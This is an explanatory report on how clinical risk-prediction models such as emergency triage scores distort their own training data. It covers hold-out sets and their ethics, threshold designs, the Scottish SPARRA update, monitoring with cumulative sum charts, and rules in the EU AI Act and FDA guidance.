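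The best size grows with the square root of the number of patients, so small departments have to withhold a larger share. With 4,000 patients a year and annual updates, the best size is about 450 patients, or 11%. The total is then 17 extra deteriorations, about a fifth of the 80 that the score could prevent. Such a department might pool its records with other hospitals or update less often. Withholding the score for whole weeks raises the best size. If patients in the same week each provide only half as much information, k₂(n) becomes 2/n, and the best size for 100,000 patients rises to about 3,160, with about 125 extra deteriorations.

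In practice k₂(n) is hard to know. Analysts can train models on smaller and smaller parts of their existing clean data to see how the error grows, but they also have to estimate how many deteriorations a given error causes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest using expert opinion or a few direct measurements.

They applied the method to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best size for the hold-out set was about 12,700, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,800 to 14,600. The estimated risk was 2.35% in the hold-out set and 2.03% among other women, which implies about 40 extra cases in that set. The researchers did not have the original patient data, so they simulated how the model's accuracy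 improves with more training records. They advise withholding scores late in the period between updates, so that the records are recent when the model is updated.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm from never updating, or from updating naively, grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. It grows more slowly with a hold-out set and frequent enough updates. They assume that risk drifts unpredictably, that the harm from a poor score is proportional to its squared error, and that the hospital can't record what staff did because of the score. If the hospital can record this, the causal methods described earlier may lead to fewer deteriorations than a hold-out set.

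### The ethical dispute

Doctors normally have to use any information that could help the patient, but a hold-out set withholds some of it. Chislett and colleagues point out that the usual justification for a randomised trial doesn't apply. A trial requires equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which group will do better. There is no such uncertainty if the score is known to help, and the hospital has no reason to use a score that doesn't help.

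They reply that a hold-out set has a different purpose from a trial. A trial compares a new treatment with steady existing care, whereas a hold-out set is used to restore the accuracy of a prediction model, which gets worse over time if nobody updates it. An uncorrected update also harms people, because it gives high-risk patients falsely low scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that a hold-out set confines the harm to the people in it, while every alternative spreads inaccurate scores across the whole population.

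Hospitals often don't know whether their score helps, though the equipoise argument assumes they do. For CHARTwatch, the Toronto ward model, the estimated effect on deaths was compatible with a large benefit or none. A hospital in that position could justify withholding the score on the same grounds as an ordinary trial. Even when a model has been proven to help, its benefit becomes less certain as the evidence ages.

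British hospitals don't necessarily need patients' consent to train a model on their records, but Chislett and colleagues think that withholding a useful score may ethically require it. Asking for consent would probably bias the sample, since people who volunteer differ from those who don't. The next model would then be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer, and groups that often volunteer would bear more of the harm of going without a score. Withholding scores could also mislead patients, because those who know that the hospital uses a score will assume they have one.

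In the worked example, each patient whose score is withheld accepts an extra risk of 2 percentage points so that later patients have an extra risk of less than 0.05 points. These patients may never benefit from the update themselves. Random selection at least prevents any group from bearing more than its share of the risk. Withholding scores from whole hospitals gives everyone in a hospital the same standard of care, but that standard then depends on where a patient lives.

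Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether it is ethical to withhold a score depends on the outcome it predicts. They accept a hold-out set for a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission over the next year, because general practitioners have time to act and other information to use. For a hospital sepsis alert, they call a hold-out set a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to consent freely.

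Emergency triage is closer to the sepsis alert, but hiding all scores for a week doesn't harm every patient in a queue. In the running example, it raises the risk of the 200 flagged patients from 12% to 30% and lowers the risk of the other 800 from 7% to 5%. Individual consent is also impractical, because giving one patient priority on request changes how long others wait.

A department could compromise by always showing the scores of patients at very high risk. It would then have no clean records for those patients, so it would have to leave them out of any claim about what risk would be without the model.

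### Random order among near-equal scores

Suppose two waiting patients have scores of 19% and 20%. No triage model is accurate enough to rank them reliably, so the department can have software randomly choose who goes first. Each has a 50% chance of going first, which provides overlap and prevents confounding. If both need about the same amount of the doctor's time, nobody else's wait changes, so the queue doesn't distort the comparison.

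This design estimates the benefit of being seen slightly sooner and does patients almost no harm. But it produces little information, because swapping neighbours changes each wait by only about 10 minutes. If the 18-point benefit of early care in the running example built up evenly over the 30 minutes that a flag saves, 10 minutes would account for 6 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 850 patients in each position, compared with 80 for the full 18 points.

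The department can get a larger difference in waiting times by randomising the flag itself within a narrow band around the threshold, such as scores from 18% to 22%. Flagged patients in the band would wait about 38 minutes less than unflagged patients in the band. To avoid delaying everyone else, the department should keep the total number of flags the same. Neither version shows what would happen if a patient with a score of 60% had to wait, because such patients always go first.

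### Patients on either side of a threshold

A threshold can provide a similar comparison without randomisation. If the threshold is 20%, a patient who scores 20.1% gets a flag and one who scores 19.9% doesn't, although they are nearly the same. In a regression discontinuity design, analysts fit one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it. The gap between the lines at the threshold estimates the effect of the flag on patients there.

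The Stanford study by Gallo and colleagues used this design for a deterioration score from 0 to 100 that alerted a nurse and a doctor at a threshold of 65. Only 963 of 9,938 patients were within 7 points of the threshold. Emergency escalations fell by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), but the interval includes zero when the analysis includes patients more than 9 points from the threshold. The estimated change in deaths was −0.4 percentage points (−6.4 to 5.6).

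The design withholds nothing beyond what the threshold already withholds, but it has several weaknesses:

- It says nothing reliable about patients far from the threshold, who include those at highest risk.
- It fails if staff can nudge a score over the line, for instance by measuring blood pressure again. A cluster of patients just above the threshold is a warning sign.
- It can mislead when a score changes during the stay. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which the alert itself could have lowered by prompting treatment. They found no sign of this.
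- In a queue, it compares a flagged patient's wait of about 10 minutes with an unflagged patient's wait of 48, not with the 40 minutes that both would face without the model. It therefore measures the benefit of a flag, not of having the model.

### Threshold designs for models that keep changing

An ordinary threshold design assumes that the model and the threshold stay fixed. If analysts update either using earlier patients' outcomes, one patient's treatment affects the next patient's score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to this case.

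The researchers first calculate the score each patient would have received under every version of the model. With two versions, a patient might have scores of 12% and 16%. Patients with the same pair of scores may have arrived under different versions or thresholds, so some received the treatment and others did not. The researchers then model the outcome as a function of these sets of scores, fitting separate curves for treated and untreated patients. They average the difference between the curves over patients whose current score is near the current threshold. If there are many versions, they compress the scores into a few components before fitting the curves.

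The method was tested on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease, with patients drawn from an American health survey. The table shows the effect at the final threshold in one run of 3,000 patients.

| What changes over time | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a preventive visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 |
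| Threshold, for a new cholesterol drug | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
| Threshold, to treat three patients for each one who benefits | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
| Model, through recalibration | Cardiovascular events | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 |
| Model, by removing race and gender | Cardiovascular events | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 |

All the intervals include the true effect, but the estimates are over 40% too high in the two runs where the model itself changed. Across 2,000 repeats of each simulation, the method had less bias and a smaller average squared error than four alternatives, including weighting and a doubly robust estimator.

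Updating the threshold can even help, because similar patients then receive different care. Someone with a 12% risk gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. But frequent updates can respond to random noise. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend an initial period without changes, then infrequent updates that move the threshold only part of the way to the new estimate.

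Two of their assumptions are doubtful in triage. They assume that the mix of patients and how patients respond to treatment stay the same, yet ordinary drift is a main reason for updating a model. Drift could look like an effect of treatment when early patients are compared with late ones. They also assume that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment. They allow earlier patients to affect a later patient's score, but not how long that patient waits.

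### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes

Before choosing a design, a hospital may want to know whether predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl, in their July 2026 paper, propose testing this before anyone trains a model. Software assigns each case a positive or negative prediction by a simulated coin toss, staff respond as they normally would, and analysts compare the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. The test uses random predictions because a good model gives different predictions to patients who already differ in risk, so their outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

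They derive the number of cases needed in each group. If the outcome rates are a and b, s is their sum and d their difference, then at the 5% significance level

cases per group = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

For the drop from 30% to 12%, s is 0.42 and d is 0.18, so the formula gives about 40 cases. For the rise from 5% to 7%, it gives about 1,080. These are roughly half the numbers from the standard calculation used earlier, because the formula gives the number of cases at which an average result only just reaches significance. With that many cases, the test would miss a real effect about half the time, so a hospital should plan for at least twice as many.

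Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset built to study this question, so they used one from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. They treated the position on the page as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. They found no effect in the women's section.

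A hospital could not defend assigning urgent flags by coin toss to all emergency patients, so it would have to restrict the test to patients with similar scores. The test can also miss effects that differ between patients, because benefit to some can cancel out harm to others, as in the earlier calibration example. When patients are in a queue, a positive result shows only that a patient's place in it affects their outcome. The model could still be moving harm from some patients to others without changing the total number of deteriorations.

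### What real trials have kept as clean data

The largest example is SCREEN, a trial of an electronic sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert uses a fixed rule based on three signs of illness. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design with ten two-month periods. The alert is hidden on every ward in the first period, and in each later period five more wards, in random order, switch it on.

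The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* states that the alert still ran in the background where it was hidden from staff. In 225 of the 450 scheduled ward-periods, the records therefore show whom the alert would have flagged, although staff never saw it. NEJM Clinician reports that about 60,000 adults took part, and PSL Hub's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with the alert.

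Such records have a weakness for retraining because most of the clean data come from early in the trial and most of the influenced data from late in it. The COVID-19 pandemic began in between, and some wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients. An analyst has to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the alert.

Stanford kept similar clean data because its software calculated scores without showing them on each ward until the deterioration alert was introduced there. Gallo and colleagues used these records to check their threshold design, since hidden scores should not affect outcomes. Among 1,731 patients near the threshold, the estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1, so they found no sign of a false effect.

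The model may have influenced some of these records. They include patients from wards without the alert when other wards already had it. The study's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, notes that nurses spend most of the day on one ward but doctors visit many. A doctor who had learned from alerts on one ward could have treated patients differently on another.

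In a stepped-wedge trial, data unaffected by the score runs out once the last wards start showing it. In SCREEN, no ward had a hidden alert in the final two months. A hospital that expects to retrain its model would have to keep hiding scores somewhere, for example by hiding them again in a few randomly chosen wards for part of each year.

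## Releasing an updated model and monitoring it

Analysts who have kept clean records can use them to fit a new model and replace the old one. A department without such records must also decide how staff should see the new scores, because the old model has affected the data used to fit the new one.

### Five ways to release an update

Suppose the department in the running example has used Model A with a 15% threshold for a quarter, and naive retraining has produced Model B. The table shows what would happen in the next quarter under each choice.

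| Release choice | Score with the warning sign (200 patients) | Score without it (800 patients) | Are the 200 flagged? | Deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Model A | 30% | 5% | Yes | 80 |
| Recalibrate Model A on the latest records | 12% | 7% | No | 100 |
| Replace it with Model B | 12% | 7% | No | 100 |
| Show both scores | 30% and 12% | 5% and 7% | Depends on staff | Depends on staff |
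| Show the higher score | 30% | 7% | Yes | 80 |

Keeping the old model is defensible as long as it still ranks patients well and care has changed little, but its predictions can drift away from actual outcomes over time, as EuroSCORE's did.

Recalibration maps old scores to new ones without changing the ranking. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, call it the simplest kind of update. A revision also uses other variables, and a refit fits a new model from scratch. They note that simple updates often work well in medicine because data arrive slowly, while complex ones can fit noise.

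That advice assumes the latest outcomes are the right target. Logistic recalibration, a common method, fits the equation

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

On the records made under Model A, a is −1.75 and the slope b is 0.28. The slope is low mainly because early care worked, although analysts usually read a slope far below 1 as a sign that the original predictions were too extreme. Recalibration is safe on records that the model did not influence, such as those from a hold-out set. Even on other records, it does not change who gets priority if the department has a fixed number of priority places, because the order of patients stays the same.

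The department can justify replacing the model if the new version predicts a risk that the old one could not alter and the analysts had the data to estimate that risk. Otherwise, the department may start alternating between Model A and Model B.

The case for showing both scores is that they measure different risks. Model A's 30% is the risk for a patient who is seen in order of arrival, and Model B's 12% is the risk that remains after staff have acted on Model A's score. A doctor planning care over several weeks could use both, but a triage nurse has only seconds and may pick the score that agrees with her first impression.

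Showing the higher score protects the 200, because a fall in their recorded risk can't lower their score. This is a defensible stopgap if a high score brings more care and the analysts can't tell a real fall in risk from a masked one. But if both scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the higher one is 1.7 points too high on average. The rule also never lets a score come down, so if a new drug halved the true risk of the 200, they would keep their score of 30% and other patients would go on waiting behind them. The rule is dangerous where a high predicted risk leads staff to withhold treatment, as in the ECMO example, because one model that overestimates the risk would be enough to deny a patient care.

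### Scotland's emergency admission score

The Scottish health service has faced this choice with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. General practitioners (GPs) use it to find patients who might avoid an admission with extra care. Chislett and colleagues would accept a hold-out set for this score.

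Scotland has used SPARRA since 2006, and version 3 since 2012/13. Version 3 consists of four logistic regressions, one each for frail people over 75, people aged 16 to 75 with long-term conditions, younger adults who recently attended an emergency department, and children under 16. Anyone who belongs to more than one group gets the highest of their scores. Public Health Scotland, the national agency that runs SPARRA, calculates new scores every month for about 80% of residents, according to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. The agency has not changed the version 3 model since launch.

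*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which predicts emergency admission or death within a year. The team built it from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. It combines several machine-learning models and uses a topic model, which groups diagnoses and prescriptions that tend to occur together.

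Version 4 has an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The gain is small, but it applies across a whole country. Version 4's 50,000 highest-risk people included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's did. If a fifth of admissions are avoidable, GPs using version 4 would need to intervene with about 1,500 fewer patients to prevent 3,000 admissions.

Part of this advantage may come from version 3's success. GPs could already see version 3's scores when these records were made. If they prevented some admissions among patients it scored as high-risk, version 3 looks less accurate on the records than it was, while version 4 looks accurate because it learned from the lowered risks. Model B beats Model A on the latest records for the same reason. Nobody knows how large the effect is in Scotland. Liley and colleagues say they can't observe how the health service would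 behave without version 3, because GPs everywhere can use it.

They warn that if version 4 simply replaced version 3, some people would get falsely low scores and might lose the care that had kept them out of hospital.

The researchers write that a GP would ideally act on version 3's score first, then on version 4's. Version 4 was fitted to data collected while GPs were already responding to version 3, so it predicts the risk that remains after they have done so. The researchers judged acting on the scores in turn impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two. In their tests, this slightly worsened AUROC and calibration. The true loss could be smaller. The test records count patients whose admissions GPs prevented as not admitted, so a score that estimates the risk before GPs acted will look too high.

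Public Health Scotland plans to recalculate version 4's scores every month without refitting the model, as it did with version 3. To see whether such a model would last, the researchers fitted one as of May 2014 and applied it at five dates from May 2015 to May 2017. Its AUROC did not fall significantly. Scores calculated once and never refreshed got worse, and the loss was larger than the difference between versions 3 and 4. Over three years, then, updating the inputs mattered more than updating the model. But GPs could see version 3's scores throughout the test, so the result doesn't show how version 4 would perform if they no longer could.

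The trained model might have revealed patient information, so it could not leave the secure system where the researchers had built it. The developers had to rebuild it outside that system. They reproduced the inputs exactly but not the training, and checked that AUROC and calibration were similar to the original model's. A hospital in this position should run its release tests on the version that staff will use.

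Version 4 has been close to release for years. HDR UK's *Developing a model to predict the risk of Emergency Admissions* (2021) described an updated model whose predictions GPs would receive automatically. After the developers published their results, the University of Edinburgh's *AI tool predicts risk of emergency hospital visits* announced that Public Health Scotland would start promoting the new version to health professionals. In April 2026, the project page of the Vallejos Group, which helped lead the work, still described deployment as coming soon, so version 4 was not yet in national use. It is unclear whether it has gone live since.

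Its final form is also unclear. The group described version 4 as replacing version 3 and did not mention using the higher of the two versions' scores. That may be shorthand, since a combined score would also replace version 3 on a GP's screen. If the group meant it literally, Scotland would be choosing the release that the developers warned against.

### Records to keep for the next update

Many of the corrections in earlier sections depend on knowing what staff saw and did. A hospital can't reconstruct this afterwards, so the software has to log it from the first day.

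| What to log | Why analysts will need it |
|---|---|
| The score shown, and any score calculated but not shown | To separate records that the model influenced from those it did not |
| Model version and threshold | To compare similar patients who got different priority under different versions |
| The inputs as they stood at scoring | To avoid training on results that arrived later |
| When staff first saw the score | To rule out actions that came before it |
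| Whether chance decided what staff saw, and with what probability | To weight the records correctly |
| Action taken, with times of first contact, tests and treatment | To estimate risk at each waiting time and the prevented share |
| Reason for any override | To capture what the nurse noticed and the database lacks |
| Number of patients waiting and staff on duty | To separate the model's effect from crowding |
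| Whether a test was done, and whether the person who recorded the outcome had seen the score | To find missing labels and labels that the score itself affected |

The time when staff first view a score is easy to overlook. If a doctor saw a patient at 10:05 and the nurse first opened the score at 10:20, the score cannot explain the early care. A system that logs only when the score was calculated would count this patient as helped by the model.

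Nurses' reasons for overriding the model are useful but incomplete. In the quarter when staff saw only 140 of the 200 flagged patients early, the analysts needed each patient's severity to recover the true risks of 12% and 30%. Override reasons would cover only the 60 patients whom nurses kept waiting against the model's advice. Nurses should therefore also record a quick judgment of severity when they agree with the model, at least for a random sample of patients.

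The last row of the table matters most when the outcome depends partly on opinion. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. The researchers hid the model's predictions from the people who assessed patients for delirium, because seeing a high score might have influenced the diagnosis.

### Which quantity to monitor

A control chart plots a statistic over time against limits that mark its normal range, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses them. Factories have long used them to detect faults. Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues, some of them at the FDA, have adapted the method to medical prediction models.

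In their 2022 overview, Feng and colleagues suggest separate charts for the model's inputs, for the outcome and for the relationship between them. Input charts suit triage well, because age, complaint and vital signs are available on arrival and the score has had little chance to affect them. These charts can show that the patients have changed, but not that the model has become less accurate. When the outcome takes a long time to observe, Feng and colleagues recommend tracking an earlier one, such as death within 5 days for a model that predicts death within 30.

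Accuracy charts are harder to interpret because a successful model can seem to get worse. Ansari and colleagues' correction for this does not work in a queue.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several alternatives for a model of hospital readmission within 30 days. The model predicts two risks for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment after five days and one without, and a doctor then chooses. The researchers considered three quantities to track:

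- the positive and negative predictive values under each option, averaged over all patients
- the same values within chosen subgroups
- whether the predictions are too extreme for any kind of patient

The last condition is

s × (predicted risk − true risk) ≤ δ

where s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and δ is the error the hospital is willing to tolerate.

Analysts can estimate each quantity from ordinary records or from data on patients whose care was chosen at random. Estimating the predictive values from ordinary records requires inverse probability weights, which assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding. It also requires a preliminary study in which doctors already use the model and analysts learn how the doctors respond to it. The check for extreme predictions compares each prediction with the outcome under the option the patient received. It needs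 no weights or preliminary study, but it still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

In simulations, the researchers raised patients' risk partway through and counted how often each chart detected the change. A naive chart, which ignored the model's influence on treatment, was the fastest when everyone's risk changed but one of the slowest in some other cases. Among the charts that accounted for this influence, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting the change. Randomising care sped up detection only when the change affected the option that doctors rarely chose.

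This check needs adjusting for triage. Nearly all triage scores are below 50%, so s is −1 and the chart detects only underestimates of risk, the more dangerous error for patients who wait. It would miss a group that keeps its priority after its risk has fallen. Using the department's own threshold instead of 50% would let the chart detect overestimates among flagged patients and underestimates among the others, which are the errors that put patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

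### How a cumulative sum chart works

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng and her colleagues follow only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment has altered their outcomes. In triage, the nearest equivalent is the patients who waited. They mostly have low scores, so the model's AUROC or error rate in this group would be misleading. The monitoring chart instead tracks whether patients with a given score still have the same risk as when monitoring began.

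In its simplest form, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart plots

C(t) = the largest value, over all starting points, of |sum of (Y − p) from the starting point to patient t|

Here Y is the patient's label and p is the expected risk for someone with that score. If a patient with an expected risk of 7% deteriorates, the sum rises by 0.93, and if the patient stays well, it falls by 0.07. The sum stays near zero while 7% is correct and climbs if the true risk is higher. Because the chart covers every starting point, analysts don't need to know when a change began.

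Suppose the department follows 3,200 waiting patients over a year, each with an expected risk of 7%. An alarm limit of about 32 keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year near 10%. If the true risk rises to 9% at the start of the year, each patient adds 0.02 to the sum on average, and the sum crosses the limit after roughly 1,600 patients, or six months. If the risk rises to 15% instead, the sum crosses the limit after about 400 patients, or six weeks.

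The published method sets its limits by simulation and accounts for uncertainty about the initial risk. It still raised too many false alarms when the initial sample was small, so a newly opened department would need to collect data for some time before relying on it.

### Two assumptions, either of which is enough

Patients who received standard care may differ from those who received extra treatment. The chart is valid under either of two assumptions about this difference.

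One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding among patients with the same score and the same values of any other characteristics in the chart. Weak overlap makes real changes harder to detect, but it doesn't cause false alarms, because the chart doesn't cover kinds of patients who never wait.

The other assumption, constant selection bias, allows nurses to act on information that isn't in the database, provided the resulting bias stays the same. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 30% risk if they wait, but nurses send in those who look ill, so the ones who wait have a risk of only 20%. If everyone's risk then rises by 6 percentage points, the recorded risk goes from 20% to 26%. The chart shows the correct change, though not the true level, because the constant bias cancels when one risk is subtracted from another. It wouldn't cancel in a ratio of odds, so analysts who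 rely on this assumption have to chart differences in risk.

The assumption fails if nurses change how they choose. If they come to trust the score and pay less attention to how patients look, the bias might shrink from 10 points to 4, and the recorded risk would again rise from 20% to 26%. The chart would raise an alarm although no patient's risk had changed. A change in the opposite direction can hide a real problem. In one of the researchers' simulations, the chart's power to detect a shift dropped by 30% when nurses' choices changed at the same time.

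Patients who wait longer deteriorate more often, so a crowded winter could also set off the chart, even if the model had not got worse. Adding each patient's wait to the characteristics in the chart would help to separate the effect of long waits from a decline in the model.

### Nausea after surgery

The researchers tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a random forest on patients treated from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. Its inputs included sex, age, smoking, blood tests and a rating of fitness for surgery. The chart excluded patients who received two or more anti-nausea drugs, because they counted as having had extra treatment. The next 200 patients set the baseline, and monitoring began in December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm.

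The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its curve suggested that the change had begun in May. The researchers give several possible reasons: anaesthetists had changed how they used anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection with the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not show which of these was responsible. A change in how doctors used the drugs could also have caused the alarm by altering which patients remained in the chart, without any change in risk.

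They then simulated a model that was retrained after every 10 patients, using 40% of the new records for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The two sets must be separate, or the model's past outcomes would influence the predictions the chart checks. The AUROC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic, then recovered to 0.63 with retraining, and the chart raised no alarm. But splitting the data made the baseline take longer to collect, so monitoring began only in October 2020, months after the suspected change.

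The case study shows that the chart can detect ordinary drift in real records. It doesn't test how the method handles feedback, because the researchers used past records and no doctor had seen the model's predictions.

### Why heavy trust delays an alarm

When staff follow the model closely, few high-scoring patients remain in the monitored group. The researchers simulated three levels of trust in the model. At the highest, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When risk changed most among high-risk patients, detecting the change took much longer at this level than when doctors ignored the model. When risk changed as much among low-risk patients as among high-risk ones, trust made little difference to detection time and may have shortened it.

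In the running example, suppose flagged patients' risk under late care rises from 30% to 45%, perhaps because a new infection is making patients sicker. Detecting this rise against a known baseline takes about 80 flagged patients who waited.

| Share of flagged patients seen early | Flagged patients who wait, per quarter | Time to observe 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 4 months |
| 95% | 10 | 2 years |
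| 100% | 0 | Never |

The department would therefore no longer be able to identify the patients at highest risk just as its staff learned to use the model well. The researchers suggest asking in advance which patients are likely to change, and collecting extra data on them if staff nearly always treat them. Where it is ethical, that could mean withholding some scores at random.

Frequent retraining can also delay an alarm. In simulations with a large shift, it delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. With a small shift, the chart raised an alarm less than half the time, because the model often adapted before enough evidence had accumulated. Adapting quickly is good if the retraining is sound, but if the new labels contain masked deterioration, the model will look well calibrated to recorded outcomes while lowering the scores of patients who need priority.

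The Vallejos Group has since developed AMUSE, a method for deciding when to update a model. It simulates many possible episodes of drift and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find a rule that balances the drawbacks of updating against the benefits. The rule can only be as good as the simulated episodes, which for a triage model would have to include changes that the model itself causes.

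An alarm should prompt an investigation before anyone refits the model. Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a unit of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff for this work, partly because a vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. For a triage model, the unit could first check whether waits, testing rates or staff responses to the score changed around the time of the alarm. If any of them did, refitting may be the wrong remedy.

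### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk in Annex III. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

Other parts of the Act support monitoring. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require developers and users to retain the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. These interactions matter in hospitals because one model can alter the labels of another.

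These duties do not yet apply to triage models. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A triage model could belong to both categories.

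Article 15 also leaves gaps. Many hospitals use a fixed model for a year and then install a new version, and it is debatable whether such a model "continues to learn". The article refers to biased outputs, but masked deterioration also follows from accurate ones, such as Model A's correct estimate that the 200 patients had a 30% risk. The Act also does not specify how to measure a feedback loop or how much of one is acceptable. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a department that retrains every year.

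In the United States, a significant change to an approved medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Under a 2022 law, manufacturers can instead submit a predetermined change control plan in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another submission. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, assess their benefits and risks, and include a protocol for managing data, retraining and evaluating the model, and delivering updates.

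A plan can be careful in all these respects and still allow a harmful update. Suppose it permits annual retraining if the new version has at least the same AUROC as the old one and a lower squared error on the latest records. Model B meets both conditions because it ranks the two groups in the same order as Model A and has a squared error of 0.073 instead of 0.080. But after its release, 20 more patients deteriorate each quarter. The manufacturer could prevent this by requiring test records from patients whose care the old model did not influence, but the guidance leaves that decision to the manufacturer. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients may never submit a plan, so it would have to set such a condition itself.
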